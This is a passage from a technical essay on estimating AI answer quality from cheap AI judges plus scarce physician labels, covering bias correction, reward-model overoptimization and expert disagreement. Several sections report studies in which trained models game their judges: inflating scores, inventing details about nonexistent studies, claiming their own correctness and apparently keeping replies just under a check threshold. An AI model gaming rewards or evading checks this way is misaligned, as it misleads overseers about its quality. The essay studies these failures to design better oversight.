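The convergence proof in *ABC-Align* has the same feature. It bounds the average squared size of the true gradient, which is zero at an optimum. The step size multiplies the variance in this bound but not the squared bias, and the two have equal weight only at the largest step size the proof allows. With steps a tenth as large, the variance has a tenth of the weight, although training needs more steps. In the example, a = 0.2 would then contribute 0.0016 to the bound and full correction only 0.0010, and the best a would rise from 0.2 to about 0.7.

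Like the proof, this objection assumes that every step uses new expert labels. In practice, a company with 200 physician comparisons would use each of them many times. If physicians happened to see unusually few replies with dosage warnings, that shortage would affect every pass through the data instead of averaging out. Some bias could then still be worth accepting, but the relevant n is the total number of expert labels, not the number in a batch.

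Suppose the company trains in batches of 10 physician comparisons, with S = 1 and B² = 0.01. For a single batch, S/n is 0.1 and the best a is 0.09. For all 200 comparisons, S/n is 0.005 and the best a is 0.67. A method that only minimizes the error of each step would therefore give the physicians' labels far too little weight. ABC-Align's automatic tuning has this weakness, and its batches contained only 16 human-labeled comparisons in the reward-model experiments and 8 in the DPO experiments.

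### Removing the bias over time

Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that partial correction leaves a bias that more training won't remove, and they propose a remedy. Alongside the model, the software keeps a running estimate ξ of the gap between the proxy and expert gradients. After each step, it updates the estimate:

new ξ = (1 − γ) × old ξ + γ × (g_G − g_H)

With γ = 0.01, the estimate averages over roughly the last 100 steps, so it is much less noisy than the gap measured on one batch. The software subtracts (1 − a) × ξ from each gradient, which removes the remaining bias once the estimate is accurate. The model must change more slowly than the estimate, or the estimate will describe an earlier version of the model. This is why the method is called "two-timescale".

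The bias then provably fades as training continues. With suitable step sizes for a run of T steps, the bound on the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so eight times as many steps halve it. The added overhead is small, mainly the memory for one more vector the size of the gradient.

The paper doesn't test the remedy in an experiment, and its proof again assumes new expert labels at every step. If the company reuses the same 200 comparisons, the running estimate will settle on the gap in those 200, including any sampling error. The remedy would remove the judge's bias but not the uncertainty from having few physician labels.

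The experiments also do not show whether partial correction is safe when the judge's errors are systematic and serious. In the test with real reward models, only a small scoring layer was trained, not a whole language model, and accuracy was measured over all comparisons. If 2% of comparisons depended on a dosage warning, a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 2 points of accuracy, which is less than ABC-Align's gain over the next-best method in every row of that table.

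The medical company could check this by holding back some physician comparisons, including a separate set about dosage warnings, and training versions with full correction, partial correction and physician labels alone. If partial correction gives better results overall but worse ones on dosage, the company should use full correction or have physicians label more of the dosage comparisons.

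## What happens when the model is trained against the cheap judge?

The corrections so far assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new answers as on those physicians labeled. Training breaks this assumption because a model rewarded for high scores from the judge learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose the company measures the judge's errors, then trains its model to win the judge's approval. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 76% to 95%, while the physicians' rate stays at 70%. The judge's bias has grown from 6 points to 25, and every correction based on the old labels fails:

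| Estimate | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 95% | 25 |
| Judge minus the old 6-point gap | 89% | 19 |
| Tenenbein's estimate with the old acceptance rates | 85% | 15 |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 97% | 27 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst, although it did best when only the share of good answers changed. It assumes that the judge still rejects 73% of bad answers, so it treats an acceptance rate of 95% as evidence of a much better model. Reweighting the old labels wouldn't help much either, because the trained model may write answers that the old one almost never wrote.

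The judge's labels also become less informative. With these acceptance rates, the covariance between the two verdicts is highest if the judge accepts everything that physicians accept. That maximum is 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.035, which gives a ρ² of 0.12, compared with 0.57 before training. The judge can now reduce the number of physician labels needed by at most 12%.

### Why the errors grow

Some of the growth in the judge's bias comes from selection alone. Suppose the untrained model writes two independent replies to each question, and the company uses one that the judge accepts, if there is one. The judge then accepts 94% of the final answers. Physicians accept 85%, because 89% of the answers the judge accepts are good. The answers have improved, but the judge's bias has grown from 6 points to 9.

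*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for this effect when the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The real share of any gain in score equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the variances of true quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Here, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

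Quality can fall when training produces answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, a judge may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it saw, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect on GPT-3 models. A large reward model stood in for people, and its scores were the "gold" reward. Smaller reward models learned from its labels and served as the proxy. As the language models improved on the proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the results:

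gold reward = d × (α − β × d), when choosing the best of several replies

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d), when training by reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The values of α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection makes the answers worse.

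### Newer measurements

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each reply against a list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the reply met. Three stronger AI models graded the same replies but played no part in training.

The weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria before training. Of the criteria it newly credited at the first check, all three stronger models rejected 39%. By the end of training, they rejected 65%. The error rate measured on ordinary answers greatly understated the errors in what the model was learning. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

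Even training against the better judge did not guarantee better answers. When the three stronger models compared medical replies without the criteria, they chose the untrained model's reply on 78% of questions. The trained model's replies were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a sharper reversal in medical consultations. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the kind of criteria it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

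Much of this decline came from the reward adding up scores for separate criteria, which let the model make up for a missed urgent referral with easy advice. Giving credit only when the model met every criterion in a related group raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. So a developer can sometimes reduce the problem by redesigning the reward, without buying more expert labels.

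A judge's accuracy before training also doesn't show which faults the trained model will develop. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two reward models that were both 79.8% accurate. Models trained against one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before training. Models trained against the other left 67–98% of factual questions unanswered, compared with 10–21% before.

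Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Sometimes the model earns credit by claiming that its reply is correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average score of such replies fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when an AI judge regraded them under instructions to ignore these claims.

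A judge that does better on a fixed test set may not work better in training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on such tests, but their advantage often shrinks or reverses when a model trains against them.

In all of these experiments, AI models scored answers in place of experts, and the trained models were far smaller than frontier models. The results are good evidence that the judge's errors change during training, but the change could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model.

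### Measuring the trained model

The company can get an unbiased estimate again by having physicians read a random sample of the trained model's answers. Suppose the judge now wrongly accepts 26% of answers and wrongly rejects 1%. The variance of the gap between judge and physicians is then 0.27 − 0.25² = 0.21, up from 0.096 before training. With 200 new physician labels and 2,000 judge labels, the standard error of the plain correction rises from 2.3 points to 3.2, about the same as with the physician labels alone. Getting back to 2.3 points would take about 390 physician labels.

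The company needs these labels before it releases the model, but it shouldn't wait until the end of training to buy any. Otherwise, it could pay for a whole run before discovering that the answers had stopped improving.

Suppose the team training the model sets aside n physician labels to track the true acceptance rate during training. It splits them equally among k evenly spaced checks, the first at the start of training. Each check measures the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the physicians', and the team uses that gap to correct the judge's rate until the next check. The judge already scores the training answers, so its labels cost nothing extra.

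More checks keep the correction up to date, but each one has fewer labels. If the judge's bias grows steadily by a total of B, each correction is out of date by up to B/k. Averaged over training, the squared error from this is B²/(3k²). Each check has n/k labels, so the variance is kV/n, where V is the variance of the gap. Together,

mean squared error = B²/(3k²) + kV/n

This is lowest at

k = (2B²n / 3V)^(1/3)

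In the example, B is 0.19 and V averages about 0.15. With 240 labels, the best k is 3.4:

| Checks | Labels per check | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 120 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 20 | 8.7 |

Three or four checks give half the error of a single check at the start. The best number of checks grows with the cube root of the number of labels, so a company with eight times as many labels should only double the number of checks and make each one four times as large.

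The number of labels in each check should be proportional to the square root of V at the time of that check, by the same argument as for Neyman allocation. In the example, a check at the end of training should have about 1.5 times as many labels as one at the start.

Bias doesn't always grow steadily either. In the repeated training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 32 points over 300 steps, and 20 of those points were lost in the first 50. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the unsupported share of the proxy gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The company should therefore schedule one check soon after training begins and keep some labels for later.

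Cheap signals can help a team decide when to buy more expert labels. One is how often the training judge disagrees with a second judge that has no influence on the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with an outside judge. The first passed answers that the second failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

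Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the grading criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. This difference stopped shrinking at about the point in training when the stronger models' scores stopped rising. Neither signal can replace the physicians, because a second judge may share the first one's mistakes and a model can learn to satisfy poor criteria.

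### Using expert labels to steer training

The idea of random expert checks during training goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In blog posts from 2015 and 2016, he proposed that a person evaluate a small, random share of a system's decisions while it keeps learning. If the system can't predict which decisions the person will check, it has an incentive to do well on all of them.

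Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested a related method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short clips of an agent's behavior throughout training, and a reward model learned from their choices. Results were worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

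Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer trains the model in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and builds a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same, the gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Using k rounds adds βd × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The α term doesn't change, so this schedule doesn't recover the gains lost to ordinary noise in the reward model.

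*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, where a larger reward model provided the labels in place of people. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank, but improvements became small after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest labels still clearly beat the first round with the same number of labels, so the benefit came partly from the labels being fresh.

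Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from a badly overoptimized version often failed to recover, which is another reason to check early.

A large batch of labels bought in advance has sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution:

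gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only about 40%. Results from reward models trained with M in this range fit this slow growth well. The theory doesn't cover labels collected in response to earlier results, so it can't be used to estimate how much a developer would gain by spreading the labels out over time.

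Labels for improving the judge should also cover different answers from labels for measuring the average. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the success of training depends mainly on how accurate the reward is among the best answers. A company could therefore retrain the judge on physicians' comparisons of the answers it scores highest, but would still need a separate random sample to measure the acceptance rate.

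Expert verdicts can also enter the reward directly. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on a random share of replies and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the reply by more than a set amount. They kept the share multiplied by the penalty size constant, so the penalty was larger when fewer replies were checked. AI judges preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 71.4% of the time when 20% of replies were checked with a mild penalty, but only 67.2% when 2% were checked with a severe one. Without checks, the figure was 66.6%. Rare, severe penalties made the training signal erratic, which partly explains why they worked less well than frequent, mild ones.

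Checking random replies improved the model about as much per check as checking replies on which two reward models disagreed. As the model changed, the share of replies that triggered a targeted check rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, which raised the cost. There was weak evidence that the model was learning to keep its replies just below the threshold that triggered a check.

This method would be far too expensive with physicians. Each training run produced about 307,000 replies, so having physicians check even 2% of them at $20 each would cost about $123,000. A company with a few hundred labels would do better to use them to decide when to stop training or when to retrain the judge.

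### When success on a proxy carries over

Fresh expert labels help only if experts can evaluate the task. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider cases in which experts can't do this reliably. They focus on AI agents that carry out safety research. Their example of a *true task* is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A *training proxy*, which is easier to train for, might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

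They set out three conditions for relying on the proxy:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This remains so when the system moves from training to real use.
3. The performance itself also carries over to real use.

In the medical example, the proxy is getting the judge's approval and the true task is giving answers that physicians would accept. The first condition fails because the judge's acceptance rate rose by 19 points and the physicians' didn't rise. The second would fail if the judge graded answers to the training questions accurately but made errors on real patients' messages because of their slang. The third would fail if the model itself gave worse answers to those messages.

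Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the move to real use, since developers can keep training the model on the data it produces. The medical company would need new physician labels to do that, because the judge would be biased on the new data too.

The first condition is harder to check when nobody can evaluate the true task. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, both of which they consider open problems. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalizes to predict when success on a proxy will carry over to the true task, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, for example by breaking it into parts for people to judge. They warn that some parts may still be hard to judge, and that the verdicts are hard to combine when their errors are correlated.

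## What if the experts are wrong?

So far, the physicians' average verdict has counted as the truth, an assumption Kim states outright. But physicians can be wrong in two ways. One physician may accept an answer that most others would reject, and errors like this largely average out over many labels. Or most physicians may make the same mistake, for example because they learned a guideline that is now out of date, and more labels don't remove that error.

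### One label each, or several?

Suppose physicians' opinions of the company's answers are divided like this:

| Share of answers | Physicians who would accept them |
|---|---|
| 36% | All |
| 40% | Four in five |
| 10% | One in five |
| 14% | None |

The average acceptance rate is 70%, as before, and two randomly chosen physicians would disagree on 16% of answers.

Let t be the share of physicians who would accept a given answer. The variance of a single verdict has two parts. The between-item part is the variance of t, here 0.13, and comes from real differences between answers. The within-item part is the average of t(1 − t), here 0.08, and comes from which physician happens to read the answer. They sum to 0.21, the Var(H) used in earlier sections, so the standard errors there already include random disagreement.

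If m different physicians read each of n answers, the variance of the average is

variance = (0.13 + 0.08/m) / n

More labels per answer shrink only the second part, while more answers shrink both. With $5,000 for physicians and no judge, the company could choose among these designs:

| Answers | Labels per answer | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 125 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 83 | 3 | 4.3 |
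| 50 | 5 | 5.4 |

Repeated labels can pay off when the answers themselves are expensive. Survey statisticians face the same choice in two-stage cluster sampling, where, as the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) explain, a surveyor decides how many clusters to sample and how many elements to take from each. Here an answer is a cluster and a verdict is an element. If an answer costs c_i before anyone labels it, the best number of labels per answer is

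m = √[ (c_i/c_h) × (within-item variance / between-item variance) ]

Two labels per answer are better than one when the cost of a new answer divided by the cost of a label, c_i/c_h, is above 2 × 0.13/0.08, or 3.25. At $20 a label, each new answer would have to cost more than $65, as it might if it came from a recorded consultation with a real patient.

Labeling more items once is also better than labeling fewer items several times when the aim is to find the better of two models. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved this for yes-or-no tasks and large budgets, taking the majority opinion of all labelers as the truth. Suppose each label matches that majority with probability q. A majority vote of three labels per item enlarges the measured gap between the models by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as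 many items shrinks the standard error by a factor of √3, about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception for smaller budgets. The result can fail if label errors favor the worse model or if unlabeled items are expensive.

Ratings of real documents fit this pattern. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The answer changes if the company wants to know how opinion is divided. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models using distributions fitted to five datasets. For plain accuracy, one or two raters per item usually worked best. For a measure that compares the whole spread of responses, the most economical designs had 40 or more raters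 per item.

### What repeated labels are for

Repeated labels can show that the company hasn't fully defined its target. Suppose an AI judge always gave the verdict that most physicians would give. With the opinions above, it would accept 76% of answers. Compared with a randomly chosen physician, it would wrongly accept 8% and wrongly reject 2%. The invented judge in the first section has the same figures, so its 6-point bias could come entirely from the difference between an average verdict and a majority verdict.

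The company promised that physicians would accept at least 75% of the answers. The model fails if that means the average physician, who accepts 70%, but passes if it means a majority of physicians, which would accept 76%. Panels fall in between, with the majority on a panel of three accepting 73% and the majority on a panel of five accepting 74%. The company can't tell these cases apart with one label per answer, because that doesn't show whether physicians are split on a few answers or on many.

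The physicians may also be answering different questions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria can have several valid interpretations. One physician may take "acceptable" to mean safe, while another takes it to mean complete. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, using them to improve the instructions, and then switching to one label per item.

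Clearer instructions also make AI judges more useful. A judge can't predict random disagreement, so its ρ² can't exceed the between-item share of the variance, which is 0.13/0.21, or 62%. The medical judge's ρ² of 57% is already close to this limit, so reducing disagreement between physicians would help more than using a better judge.

Having physicians read half as many answers twice raises the variance less when the company uses a good judge, because the judge already predicts most of the differences between answers. The increase is 62% without a judge, while with the difference estimator, the part of the variance that comes from physician labels rises by only 17%.

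### How far experts agree about AI answers

The invented disagreement rate is realistic. In the German clinical study, Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate five AI answers to each of 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61, even though they could see a reference answer. For another 3,600 questions, two physicians rated each answer, and a third rated it too if the first two didn't reach a majority. The third physician settled 92% of the 2,770 unresolved answers. Adding a third label only where the first two conflict costs much less than collecting three for every answer, but it doesn't prove that the majority is right.

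*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to health questions met given criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The identity of the criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, and the identity of the physician explained 2.4%. The unexplained 81.8% mixes disagreement between physicians with real differences between cases. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed, 22%, helps separate the two. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within cases, which is about 60% of the total variance.

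Physicians disagreed more often when a question left out context or was ambiguous. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A company could therefore reduce disagreement by giving physicians the missing details, though these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The 2.4% that depends on the physician corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 points in how often individual physicians say yes. If one physician read all of the company's answers, reading more answers would not average out that physician's deviation from the others. If ten physicians divided the work, the differences between them would raise the standard error of the corrected estimate from 2.2 points to 3.0. With 50 physicians, it would rise only to 2.4. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation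 through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that evaluations need more raters once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits. The company should have each answer read once but spread the work over many physicians.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians made 1,296 judgments of one model's answers against detailed criteria. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements, and found an average kappa of 0.81. On whether the model had applied evidence properly, kappa was only 0.48 to 0.69.

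Some published reliability figures are for a panel's average rating, which is more reliable than a single expert's. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five expert raters. A standard conversion puts a single rater's reliability at about 0.37 to 0.76, which is the relevant range for a company that buys one label per answer.

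An AI judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better expert. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude matched physicians' scores 82% of the time on one set of cases, while physicians matched each other 77% of the time. The invented judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random physician on 90% of answers, while two physicians agree on 84%, but it makes every mistake that most physicians make.

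### When experts share an error

Experts can agree closely and still share the same error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

Suppose the company's physicians overlook an outdated recommendation, and their acceptance rate is 3 points too high as a result. The best design for $5,000 has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the total error is √(2.2² + 3²), or about 3.7 points. Quadrupling the budget halves the standard error to 1.1 points but lowers the total error only to 3.2. The company's 95% interval would contain the true rate about 73% of the time with $5,000 and less than a quarter of the time with $20,000.

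The company could instead buy better labels. Suppose physicians spend twice as long on each answer and look up the current guidelines, which raises the price to $40 and halves the shared error:

| Budget | Price of a physician label | Shared error (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $20 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| $20,000 | $20 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
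| $5,000 | $40 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| $20,000 | $40 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With a $5,000 budget, the slower reading is worth its price if it brings the shared error below about 2.2 points. With a larger budget, a smaller improvement is enough, because shared error makes up more of the total error.

Nobody knows in general how much giving raters extra time or help reduces the errors they share. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls this problem "systematic human error" and treats it as open. It lists causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It proposes testing remedies such as giving raters more time, letting them discuss their views first, weighting their labels by confidence and providing AI assistants. Each could backfire. More time means fewer labels, and people may ignore an assistant's good advice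 or follow its bad advice. Discussion can spread one physician's mistake to the others, so the company should collect independent verdicts first.

### Confirmation bias

AI assistance can lead people to make the same mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people without specialist training each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and an artificial language. They first guessed alone, then questioned an early version of GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

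Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always adopting its answers. When the model was wrong, people chose the right answer only 72 times out of 192. If they had been judging the model's answers, they would have accepted about 62% of the wrong ones and rejected about 18% of the right ones.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. In a second study, people checked the system's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

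The participants weren't experts and the models are old, so these error rates probably don't apply to physicians. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well because they knew things the model didn't. Physicians may still have that advantage, but it shrinks as models improve.

Seeing the AI judge's verdict before giving their own may sway the medical company's physicians. Suppose they adopt the judge's verdict on half of the answers where they would have disagreed. Their acceptance rate rises from 70% to 73%, and the corrected estimate rises with it. Disagreement with the judge falls from 10% to 5%, so the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.7. The evaluation looks more precise because the physicians have adopted some of the judge's mistakes. The company can prevent this by hiding the judge's verdict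 until the physicians have recorded their own.

### Substitutes for expert truth

If experts can't judge an answer reliably, the company needs other evidence of whether it was right. It could wait for the outcome. AISI's problem statement assumes that outputs have a quality someone could know in principle, for instance because their consequences turn out clearly good or bad.

However, outcomes arrive late and depend on much more than the answer. Suppose 3% of patients who receive bad advice go to the hospital within a week, compared with 2% of those who receive good advice. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 3,800 patients in each group. The groups would also have to be comparable, and they may not be, since sicker patients may ask harder questions. The outcomes of patients who ignore the advice are also weak evidence of its quality.

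The company can also measure its physicians' own error rates. It can give them questions with known answers, as Recchia and colleagues did, or plant errors, for example by changing a dose in a correct answer. Suppose physicians accept 95% of answers known to be good and reject 80% of those with planted errors. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which earlier corrected the judge, can then correct the physicians. If they accept 70% of the real answers, the estimated share of good ones is

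(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 67%

This takes many labels. Reviewing 100 planted errors costs $2,000, and uncertainty about the 80% alone still adds a standard error of 1.8 points.

Questions with known answers tend to be ones experts can settle, so physicians may do better on them than on the disputed questions that matter most. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own. If physicians caught only 60% of the model's own errors, the share of good answers would be 55%, not 67%.

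The frequency of planted errors matters too. AISI notes that reviewers struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Planting more errors could keep physicians alert, but the measured detection rate would then overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary work, unless the company kept planting errors there too. Nobody can plant a kind of mistake that no expert yet recognizes, so for those mistakes the company would have to rely on outcomes.
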